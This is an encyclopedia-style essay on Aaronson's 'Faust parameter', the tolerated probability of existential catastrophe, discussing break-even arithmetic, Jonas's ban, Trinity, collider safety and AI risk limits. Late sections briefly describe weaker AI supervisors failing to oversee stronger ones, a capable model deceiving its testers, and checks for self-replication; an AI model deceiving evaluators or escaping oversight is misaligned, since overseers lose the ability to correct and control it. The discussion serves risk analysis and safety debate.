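# The Faust Parameter: How Much Risk of Existential Catastrophe to Accept for a Large Benefit

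## What the Faust parameter measures

The Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term in February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI. The name alludes to the scholar of German legend who trades his soul to the devil for knowledge, though Aaronson's bargain puts everyone at risk, not only the person who makes it. Aaronson put his own parameter at perhaps 0.02, or one chance in fifty.

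The Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person, rule or theory allows for a given benefit. It is a special case of an acceptable-risk threshold, which engineers and regulators also use for dams, drugs and aircraft. Unlike failures in those fields, an existential catastrophe may leave no survivors to learn from it. Writers have defended thresholds from nearly zero to well above one half, mostly in arguments over whether to build AI far more capable than people.

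### Aaronson's definition

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson defined a person's Faust parameter as "the maximum probability they'd accept of an existential catastrophe" in exchange for all of us learning the answers to certain fundamental questions, insofar as they have answers. He was replying to people who wanted OpenAI and its rivals to stop, and part of his answer was curiosity. He imagined later language models proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, then supplying the true quantum theory of gravity and explaining what preceded the Big Bang, how consciousness arises and why anything exists at all. He would not want to learn the answers if the whole human race died immediately afterward, but he might accept some chance of that.

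The Faust parameter is the maximum risk a person would accept, not the risk they would prefer. Someone with a parameter of 0.02 would rather get the answers at a risk of 0.01, or at no risk. Aaronson wrote that his parameter "might be as high as" 0.02, so his actual maximum may be lower.

The answers must also reach everybody. A company that kept them secret would not have delivered the benefit, and arguably neither would a machine whose proofs no human could follow, because the definition uses the word "learn". The benefit covers only questions that can be answered, so nobody can know beforehand how much a person would get in return for accepting the risk. The question of why anything exists, for example, may have no answer.

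The working definition of "existential catastrophe" above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described threats that could cause our extinction or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life in *Existential Risks* (2002). In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) first considers defining the term as the extinction of the human species, but finds this both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because humanity will die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, and because evolving into a successor species need not be a disaster. She therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This still omits outcomes that seem about as bad: a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a remnant of humanity permanently at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent,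 or a change of climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

To include these cases, Greaves considers defining the catastrophe by what humanity loses, whether actual value, expected value or potential. If the definition requires that most of the future's value actually be lost, nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover could be certain that it qualified, because the regime might later fall. She also notes that philosophers dispute whether premature extinction would be enormously bad. The answer depends on whether the lives of possible future people count, how suffering weighs against happiness, and how humans treat other animals. Someone who doubts that extinction would be so bad may report a high Faust parameter because of that doubt rather than curiosity.

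### A tolerance, not a forecast

The Faust parameter measures how much risk of existential catastrophe a person would tolerate for a large benefit. It differs from "p(doom)", the term AI researchers use for a person's estimate of how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe is. Neither determines the other. Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain may tolerate no risk at all, while someone who thinks it is almost impossible might accept a 10% risk.

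Some readers mistook Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% for his estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he thought the probability was "merely" 2%. In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson pointed out that he had never given that estimate. He then put the probability that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity at about 2% also. He gave a similar, maybe higher, probability to the race playing a central role in saving humanity.

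Even that estimate depended on the wording. Aaronson had put the chance of existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century far above 2% before AI became a factor, and he expected AI to be involved in whatever happened because it would be involved in everything. Nine months later, in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he explained that his 2% had covered the classic "paperclip maximizer" type of scenario, in which a superintelligent machine pursues some arbitrary goal and destroys humanity on the way. He joked that he had reached the figure by taking the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends would consider sane, about 50%, and what everyone else he knew would, about 0.1%. That mean is about 2.2%. He invited readers to post a p(doom) under any definition, provided they stated it.

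A person needs both numbers to decide, and goes ahead only if the estimated risk is below the tolerated risk. An early commenter on the Aaronson post that introduced the term applied this rule correctly. The commenter argued that nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below about 0.3, so Aaronson, with a tolerance of 0.02, should want AI stopped. The two disagreed about the probability of doom, and could have done so even if their tolerances were identical.

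Aaronson's risk estimate is around 2% and his tolerance is at most 2%, so the rule alone hardly settles what he should do. (The two figures also don't cover quite the same event, since the tolerance is for any existential catastrophe and the estimate is for extinction with the AI race as a central cause.) Aaronson favored proceeding "with extreme caution". He had just considered the chance of AI saving humanity alongside the chance of it ending humanity, but his definition of the Faust parameter leaves out the benefit of rescue.

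The same slippage appears in later arguments. A commenter on a blog post by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on existential risk, said that a 1% risk of extinction was worth taking for a 99% chance of good thousand-year lives for everyone, and that even 20% deserved serious thought. Häggström replied that ordinary people would reject such a calculation and should at least be asked. He added that it was wishful thinking to suppose the risk was as small as 1%, or even 20%, under anything like present circumstances. This may well be true, but it doesn't bear on how much risk the commenter would accept, since someone prepared to accept 20% should still refuse if the real risk is 50%.

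### The break-even probability

Comparing expected values is one way to arrive at a tolerance or check one. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, orthodox decision theory recommends the option with the greatest expected value.

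Let C be the value of the catastrophe, S the value of staying on the present course and G the value of the world if the gamble succeeds. If the gamble ends in catastrophe with probability p, its expected value is

p × C + (1 − p) × G

Refusing is worth S. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability, written p*:

p* = (G − S) / (G − C)

Below p* the gamble has the higher expected value, and above it refusal does. The numerator is the value success would add, and the denominator is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes. Only the proportions matter, so it makes no difference whether one counts in years of life or units of happiness, or doubles every figure. Equivalently, the ratio of p* to 1 − p* equals the ratio of the possible gain to the possible loss. A tolerance of 0.02 therefore fits someone who thinks the loss from the catastrophe would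 be 49 times the gain from the answers.

This assumes that success is an improvement. One commenter on Aaronson's post disagreed, arguing that the point of a puzzle is producing the solution and that an AI able to solve every puzzle would leave people nothing worth doing. On this view, G is lower than S, and no risk is worth taking.

The simplest case assigns the catastrophe a value of 0, as if extinction merely ended all value, and the present course a value of 100. For each tolerance, the table gives the value success must have for that level of risk to break even.

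| Tolerated probability of catastrophe | Value of success (present course = 100, catastrophe = 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100.0001 |
| 1% | 101.0 |
| 2% | 102.0 |
| 10% | 111.1 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 |

A Faust parameter of 2% implies that a world with all the great questions answered is worth only about 2% more than the world on its present course. Another of Aaronson's commenters equated this risk with two or three Second World Wars, even before counting future lives. That comparison is fair, since 2% of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths. Both descriptions are accurate, because 2% of the value of the whole world is a great deal.

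By the same arithmetic, somebody who thought the answers would make the world one and a half times as good would have to accept up to a one-in-three chance of extinction to get them. Most people would reject that, and they might conclude that they value the answers less than they thought, or that expected value is the wrong guide when extinction is at stake. Accepting a 50% risk would make sense only if success added as much value as the catastrophe would take away. Greaves discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe" for events on that scale.

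Some of the outcomes on Greaves's list could be worse than extinction, such as a permanent tyranny in which most lives were not worth living, and C is then negative. If success is worth 102.04, the break-even probability is 2% for extinction, which counts as zero. It falls to about 1% if C is −100, as far below zero as the present course is above it, and to about 0.2% if C is −900. It rises to nearly 4% if the catastrophe leaves survivors with half of the present course's value. So a person who says "2%" and means extinction may need to give quite different answers for other outcomes that are also called existential catastrophes.

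### The standard gamble

Health economists use the same arithmetic to measure how bad an illness is. Their method, called the standard gamble, rests on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. In this theory, "utility" means how much an outcome is worth to a person. Respondents imagine living in a state of ill health and choose between keeping it for certain and taking a treatment that will either cure them or kill them. The risk of death at which they cannot decide between the two determines the utility of the illness. In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members of the general public attribute to different health states?*, a survey whose health states included psychosis, a respondent who is undecided at a 10% risk of death gives the state a utility of 0.9, and one who is undecided at a 90%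 risk gives it 0.1.

This is the break-even formula with death at 0 and full health at 1, which reduces it to p* = 1 − S. Aaronson's 0.02 therefore means that he values the present course, with its questions still open, at 0.98 on a scale where extinction is 0 and a world with all the answers is 1.

The options respondents see limit how precisely such a method can measure a small risk tolerance. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, asked 302 members of the British public about life with seizures caused by a brain tumor. The mean utility of a life with one mild seizure a year was 0.504, which corresponds to accepting about an even chance of death for a cure. But the listed risks rose in steps of ten percentage points, so a tolerance of 2% would have fallen between two options. Cooper, Fredrich and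 colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, used the same equation with a longer list of risks, from one in two down to one in a million. They recorded each person's tolerance as the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the highest risk the person accepted and the lowest they refused. They would record someone with Aaronson's tolerance, who would accept a risk of one in a hundred and refuse one in ten, at about 3%.

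There is also an established procedure for valuing fates worse than death. In *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data*, interviewers asked respondents about the worst state in a classification of health, nicknamed "the pits". Those who thought it worse than death had to choose between certain death and a gamble that led to either full health or the pits. Suppose a respondent will take that gamble only if the chance of full health is at least 90%. By the formula, the pits are then worth −9. The study would record −0.9, following a convention that stops any state from falling below −1. The convention may be harmless in a health survey, but a Faust parameter is sensitive to it. With the values used earlier, the break-even probability is about 1% if a catastrophe is worth −0.9 times the present course, and about 0.2% if it is worth −9 times.

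The analogy is limited because a patient in a standard gamble risks only their own life, while the Faust parameter involves risking the lives of billions of other people, many of whom would refuse. Cooper and colleagues came somewhat closer by also having participants choose as policymakers for a whole population that included themselves, and most were more cautious in that role than when they gambled alone. The researchers deliberately left readers to decide whether this kind of caution reflects what people really value or a bias in how they handle losses and small probabilities, and the same question applies to anyone's stated Faust parameter. A person may also name a low number because they have scruples about endangering others, in which case the formula will understate how much they value the benefit.

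### From answers to AI development

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, adapts the term to ask what probability of AI wiping out *Homo sapiens* would be acceptable in order to continue developing AI, or to release a particular model. He wrote in August 2025 with OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-5 in mind. He reads Aaronson as holding that an extinction risk under 2% is not a good enough reason to halt AI development, because humanity faces so many other threats that AI might save us from.

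That reading has some basis. In his original post, Aaronson hopes that AI might help with climate change, war and other crises, and he gave odds on it in the post that followed. But his definition mentions only answers as the benefit. Häggström broadens the benefit to whatever advanced AI may bring and narrows the catastrophe to extinction. He also applies the parameter to a company's release schedule, whereas Aaronsonposed it as a thought experiment.

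Häggström declines to state his own parameter, but he places it far above 10⁻³⁰, a probability he thinks too small to worry about, and far below the present level of risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. The example that opens his paper shows how much the benefit matters. A taxi driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Under the formula, someone with forty years left to live should accept a risk of only about one in four million to save five minutes. The same passenger might accept a 1% risk for a cure for a fatal disease.

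A bare "2%" therefore doesn't specify the benefit, the catastrophe, or the period over which the risk applies. Aaronson imagined humanity learning the answers and then perhaps dying immediately, but the danger from a new technology may be spread over decades. A 2% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.02% a year, while a 2% risk every year would make extinction within the century more likely than not. The figure also doesn't specify how many times a person would take the gamble. Häggström warns that if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each rival's next model too, and that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

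Refusing the gamble is also risky. Suppose that humanity faces a 10% baseline risk, the risk of catastrophe that remains if nobody takes the gamble, and that this lowers the value of the present course from 100 to 90. If success brings the answers but leaves the other dangers unchanged, the break-even probability is still 2%, now counted as risk added to the baseline. If success also removes the other dangers, it rises to nearly 12%. Aaronson's 0.02 must be an added risk, because he put the baseline well above 2% even without AI. A 2% limit on the total probability of catastrophe would already have been exceeded, whatever OpenAI did next.

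## The case for accepting no risk, or almost none

A 2% chance of existential catastrophe is far more than many writers would accept for any benefit. Some hold that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence at all. Others concede that no action is free of risk and look for an acceptably low limit, usually by borrowing from physics or engineering. Their limits range from a few in a million down to one in a quadrillion a year.

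### Jonas's ban

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the ban its best-known form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984). His rule is that neither the existence nor the "essence" of humanity as a whole may ever be "made a stake in the hazards of action". He also put it as a command: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

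Jonas argued that modern technology, unlike anything people did in earlier centuries, can end human life or permanently alter it, but that people's ability to predict its effects has not kept up with its power (Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He therefore gave the fearful forecast priority when it conflicted with a hopeful one. He called his method a "heuristics of fear" and held that people should picture the catastrophe as vividly as they can, because they find out what they value by noticing what they would hate to lose.

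The rule is about how to act rather than what to believe, so someone may find the hopeful forecast better supported and still have good reason to act on the fearful one. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, compares following the rule to buying fire insurance, which people do without expecting their houses to burn down.

In a section of his book on the element of wager in human action, Jonas argued that everything people do puts somebody else's interests at some risk, so he could not forbid such gambles altogether and judged them by their purpose. A statesman may stake a nation's existence to avert an unbearable evil, such as enslavement, but not to turn a tolerable life into a splendid one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Most technological ventures aim at improvement, and the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology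 Philosophy and Faith* identifies the attitude Jonas opposed as "meliorism", the presumption that the human lot must be improved at all costs. People have always lived without knowing why anything exists, so answers to humanity's greatest questions would also be an improvement of this kind, and Jonas's Faust parameter would be zero.

He drops even the exception for averting an evil when all of humanity is at stake. He compares this to medicine, where an imperfect palliative is better than a promising cure that might kill the patient. A sick person may still choose the cure, but in his view nobody may take such a risk on behalf of the species. This would rule out gambling on AI to rescue humanity from climate change or war, which was part of Aaronson's case for going on. But the comparison holds only if the patient can survive on palliatives. If the disease is also fatal, refusing the cure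 also risks the patient's life, and the ban no longer determines which option to choose.

Dinneen points out that Jonas presented his rule as an axiom, without claiming to have proved it, and rested his ethics on another axiom, that a world containing purposes is better than a world without any. In an endnote, Jonas conceded that the second axiom exploits a "spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives. Most people share that preference, but the argument gives those who don't no reason to change their minds.

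The word "essence" also makes the ban very broad. Jonas counted nuclear reactors as well as nuclear weapons among the apocalyptic threats, according to Rendall. He also attacked the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch's vision of a future in which technology removes all drudgery and work becomes a hobby. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he argued that people in such a world would know that nothing they did really mattered, and would lose their dignity along with their work. A machine that answered every great question might therefore break Jonas's rule even if it killed nobody.

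### When the worst case should decide

Jonas's rule resembles one from decision theory called "maximin", which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. This makes it attractive when nobody knows the odds, but it can also make it absurd. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option is worth 7 in the better circumstances and 6 in the worse ones, and the other is worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, because 6 is more than 5. But if the better circumstances have a probability of 99%, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9, so that choice gives up more than half the expected value to avoid a possible loss of one unit.

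In a 2006 paper that the encyclopedia summarizes, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed four conditions under which the rule is reasonable. He adapted them from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. The decision-makers must have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, which implies that the guaranteed minimum is acceptable. The threats must be realistic. Gardiner's everyday example of a case that meets these conditions is buying insurance, and he thought climate change also met them.

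Aaronson's thought experiment does not meet the condition about probabilities, because a person answering it knows the exact risk. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two defenses of pessimism. A person may act as if the odds are bad because nobody can state them precisely, or may give worse outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. Only the second defense could justify a low Faust parameter in the thought experiment. In real decisions about AI, not knowing the odds is a more natural reason for caution, since informed people's estimates of the danger range from under 1% to over 50%.

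How much people care about the possible gains depends on who they are. Someone who is healthy and content with the world may not mind waiting for the answers, but someone dying of a disease that AI might cure will mind a great deal.

The requirement of an acceptable minimum is harder to meet. If humanity may die out anyway, refusing the gamble doesn't guarantee such a minimum. Extinction is then the worst case of both options, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) makes a similar objection to using Rawls's conditions in climate policy. Rawls imagined a single decision-maker with two well-defined options, one of them safe. Climate policy has no single decision-maker, nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free world energy system would look like, and the measures needed to build one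 may carry catastrophic risks of their own. The objection is weaker against a halt to AI development, since not building a machine is a fairly well-defined option. But governments would still have to agree on a halt and enforce it, perhaps against rivals with nuclear weapons.

Another rule that needs no probabilities, "minimax regret", gives some weight to missed benefits. Regret here means the difference between what a person gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The earlier values were 0 for extinction, 100 for the present course and 102 for a world with the answers. Refusing a gamble that would have succeeded therefore gives a regret of 2, while accepting one that fails gives a regret of 100, so the rule recommends refusal. It would recommend the gamble only if success added more than catastrophe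 destroyed, which is also the condition for a break-even probability above one half.

So both rules forbid Aaronson's bargain whatever the odds, even if the chance of catastrophe is far smaller than one in a trillion. That is hard to accept when the odds are known. Precautionary rules also face formal objections. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that any serious precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Defenders replied that he had assumed people could at least compare the likelihoods of outcomes, which they cannot do in the cases the principle is meant for. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his result to such cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions about caution better than any single rule does.

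### Crossing the street

A ban on all risk to humanity's existence would forbid almost everything. Häggström observes that whenever he crosses a street, he runs some risk, which he guesses is greater than 10⁻³⁰, of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Such chains are uncommon, but in Sarajevo in 1914 some wrong turns and chance meetings led to the First World War. Staying at home would not reduce the risk to zero. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has similarly objected that strong precautionary principles prohibit both regulating and not regulating, since each carries some possible risk.

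Deliberateness doesn't separate building a dangerous machine from crossing the street very well, though defenders of a ban might reply that the builder deliberately puts humanity at stake, whereas crossing the street is an ordinary part of life. Neither the builder nor the pedestrian intends a catastrophe, and a pedestrian who has read Häggström's paper crosses knowing the risk.

In Rendall's better version of the reply, the ban applies only where people have reason to think one option endangers humanity more than the alternative. A chance meeting in the street can prevent a war as well as cause one, so a pedestrian normally has no more reason to fear crossing than staying put. Greenhouse gases are different, because scientists understand how they could do great damage and have good reason to think higher concentrations are more dangerous. Rendall puts thermonuclear war in the same class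 and thinks few other risks belong there for now.

Rendall admits that the opposing chances are unlikely to cancel exactly. He borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, in which television broadcasts attract visitors from outer space, who might destroy the Earth or save it from another threat. If someone judged, on a vague hunch, that destruction was very slightly likelier, a strict ban on such risks would require taking every television station off the air. Rendall doesn't dismiss this worry out of hand, and suggests that it seems absurd partly because people are used to television. But he would restrict Jonas's imperative to a small number of apocalyptic risks. He defends it as a practical rule. People would otherwise take such gambles too lightly, he argues, so ruling them out should work better than calculating the expected value each time.

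Jonas gave priority only to well-grounded possibilities of disaster, which he distinguished from "mere fearful fantasies". This doesn't set a minimum probability, since a threat can be well-grounded and still very unlikely. The bioethicist David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, holds that scientific arguments can make a threat plausible even when people think it all but impossible. Limiting the ban to credible threats makes it more manageable. Once scientists have described a credible way in which an action could end humanity, nobody may take that action until somebody has shown that it would not. The rule doesn't specify how convincing that demonstration has to be, which the physicists of the Manhattan Project had to decide.

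### The Trinity test

Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A fission explosion reaches tens of millions of degrees, hot enough to fuse light atomic nuclei and release more energy. Science Musings (1992) describes the fear that fusing nitrogen in the air might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans and turn the planet into one enormous bomb. By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, was taking the possibility seriously and discussed it with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. Several physicists worked on the calculations. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1991 that they had found ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

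The written analysis, by the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, was a little less confident. They concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but in their last sentence, which Häggström quotes, they called "further work on the subject highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental foundation. Häggström concludes that the people who went ahead with Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945 did not know that the atmosphere was safe. He may be right, but the physicists' report dates from 1946, so its caveat is not evidence of what the project's leaders had read before the test.

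Compton is the source of the most famous number in this debate, though accounts of it conflict. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for *The American Weekly* in 1959. Drawing on her article, Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance of disaster below three in a million. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science writer John Horgan, reports instead that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. Horgan notes that the physicist H. C. Dudley recalled the interview in a 1975 article.

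These numbers differ by a factor of nine. Three in a million is a limit on acceptable risk, like a Faust parameter, while one in three million is an estimate of the risk itself. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the limit would have allowed some 7,000 expected deaths, whereas the estimate implies fewer than 800. Most likely, the calculated risk was slightly below Compton's limit of three in a million, and someone later reversed the figure to one in three million.

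Even the original version is a recollection, published about 17 years after the conversation. Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, had described a stricter condition, that nobody should ever build the bombs unless calculations firmly and reliably showed that they could not ignite the air or the sea. This is close to the workable form of Jonas's ban. Bethe's account also conflicts with a figure of three in a million, since he told Horgan that it never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire.

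Horgan quotes Compton as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton thus refused, as Jonas later would, to gamble with humanity's survival even to avert a great evil. By the time of the test, Germany had surrendered, and the danger that had prompted the project was gone.

### What one in a million costs

Häggström asks whether a risk of one in a million would be acceptable for a new AI model. If the model has that chance of killing all eight billion people, then on average it kills

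8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 people,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not conclude that the risk is therefore forbidden. Decision theorists disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses, so he gives the sum serious weight without treating it as decisive. The toll would be far higher if it included people who would otherwise have lived in the future.

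Expected deaths alone cannot justify a limit near zero. Traffic accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and few people want to abolish cars. A one-in-a-million risk of human extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, as many as traffic causes every two and a half days. A medicine that carried this risk but saved 100,000 lives would on average save far more people than it killed. Someone who would still refuse it must think that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, or that nobody may expose people to such a risk without their agreement.

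Another reason for a low limit is that small risks add up when gambles are repeated. A thousand gambles a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, would create a nearly 10% chance of extinction within a century. Street crossings would add far less risk. If each had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending the world, and everyone alive crossed one street a day, the total risk would be about three in a quintillion a year.

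### Colliders and flawed arguments

Physicists returned to the question in the 1990s, while building more powerful particle colliders. A collider's main benefit is knowledge of fundamental physics, so colliders are the nearest real case to Aaronson's bargain. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a black hole or tip empty space into a lower energy state. Others feared "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert all the matter they touched into strange matter.

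Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gave theoretical reasons for dismissing each fear. They also pointed out that cosmic rays had been producing comparable collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used astronomical evidence to put the chance of a strangelet disaster below two in a hundred million.

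Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to treating such bounds as reassuring. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he converted them into expected deaths, using a world population of six billion. The bound of two in a hundred million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious of the Brookhaven group's bounds, about one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent argued that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, a collider's risk of catastrophe should be no higher than about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year, even if future generations are given no value. Counting them would justify an even lower limit.

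Kent criticized the standard by which physicists judged RHIC safe, but he did not argue that the collider was dangerous. In Buck's version of the Trinity story, Compton at least set a limit on acceptable risk before he knew the result. The collider physicists calculated a bound on the risk from the available evidence and then declared it low enough. However, the Brookhaven group later put more weight on its theoretical arguments, which Kent set aside.

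When CERN prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, its safety review estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programs. Critics had objected that particles created by cosmic rays move fast and may fly straight through the planet, whereas some from a collider may be slow enough to stay. The review therefore also relied on the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast particles.

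A limit as low as Kent's is very hard to prove that one has met. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that the result of a safety calculation can be no more reliable than the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report normally gives only the risk of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be one in a thousand if this report contained one. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

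Such mistakes have happened. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Even if every collider report were wrong, the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth might still be minute. If that chance were one in a billion, rather than the one in a thousand used in the example, the possibility of a mistake would hardly matter. Several independent arguments also protect against error better than one, because all of them would have to fail together. The collider physicists could appeal to theory, to the Moon and to dense stars, but AI developers have no such natural experiment to cite.

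### Engineering limits for AI

Some AI researchers want developers to meet risk limits like those for nuclear plants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was a reviewer for the December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies. He asked for proof that the companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control of their systems to one in 100 million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He said they had instead admitted to risks of between one in ten and one in three.

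If loss of control killed everybody in a population of eight billion, Russell's limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year. Over a century, the limit allows a risk of about one in a million, the same as in Häggström's example. The table converts the main proposals to expected deaths in the same way.

| Proposed or reported limit | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for answers to the great questions | 2% | 160 million |
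| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Russell, for loss of control of AI | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |
| Kent, for colliders | 1 in a quadrillion a year | 0.000008 a year |

Existing safety rules imply different limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, which is 10,000 times looser than Russell's limit, but a damaged core may kill nobody. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an accident killing fifty or more people intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 per year. Scaled in proportion to eight billion deaths, that limit becomes about one in 800 billion per year, far stricter than Russell's. The British rule was not written for extinction, so this extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that Russell's limit is not extreme by the standards of industrial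 safety.

How strict a risk limit is depends on the period it covers. Aviation regulators require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. That number is smaller than Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year, but an AI system that ran all year at that hourly risk would have nearly a nine-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, almost 900 times his limit.

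In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, named the "Compton constant" after Compton. It is the probability that a race to build AI more capable than people ends in humanity losing control of the Earth, and he put it above 90%. He and three colleagues at MIT had tested how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. Against a much stronger system, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and less than 15% of the time in three other games. Results from such games are only weak evidence for a figure as high as 90%. The Compton constant is also a forecast, like p(doom), and sets no limit on the risk people should accept. Tegmark wanted companies to calculate it before going ahead, as the Manhattan Project had done.

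Nobody can yet carry out such a calculation as accurately as these limits require. Showing from experience alone that a risk is as low as one in 100 million a year would take about 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers instead combine the measurable failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers mostly test the whole system before releasing it. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers. He likens OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 to the Konopinski report. OpenAI released the model after judging that it was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, even though the report added that "further research is needed".

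Häggström would require developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. In the 1998 Wingspread statement, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists made the same demand of anyone proposing an activity that threatens health or the environment. A limit also has to bind everyone who could do the damage. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warn that when several groups can each act alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for all of them.

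A limit of one in 100 million has the same effect today as Jonas's ban if developers have to prove that they meet it, because no company could. If the evidence improved enough, the limit would permit the technology, but Jonas would still forbid it unless the evidence removed every well-grounded fear of disaster.

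## The case for accepting a few percent in exchange for knowledge

Aaronson's 0.02 is more than 6,000 times the limit that Compton reportedly set for the Trinity test. Aaronson offered the figure as a confession, without calculating it, in a long post on why he wanted language models to exist. In that post and the next, he gave three reasons for going ahead: he was curious, he thought that caution about an earlier technology had done great harm, and he expected humanity to do badly even without AI. Only his curiosity concerns the benefit in his definition of the parameter.

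### Curiosity and wonder

Aaronson wrote that "a central part of the answer is curiosity and wonder". For a million years, he wrote, humans and their extinct relatives had been the only beings on Earth capable of intelligent conversation, and now there was another kind. He compared GPT to an alien that had landed and had so far done little worse than profess love for particular humans and mislead them about the year. He wanted to learn what it could teach before anyone attacked it. Besides the Riemann hypothesis and the questions about physics and consciousness, he hoped its successors would settle the central problem of his field, P versus NP, which is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

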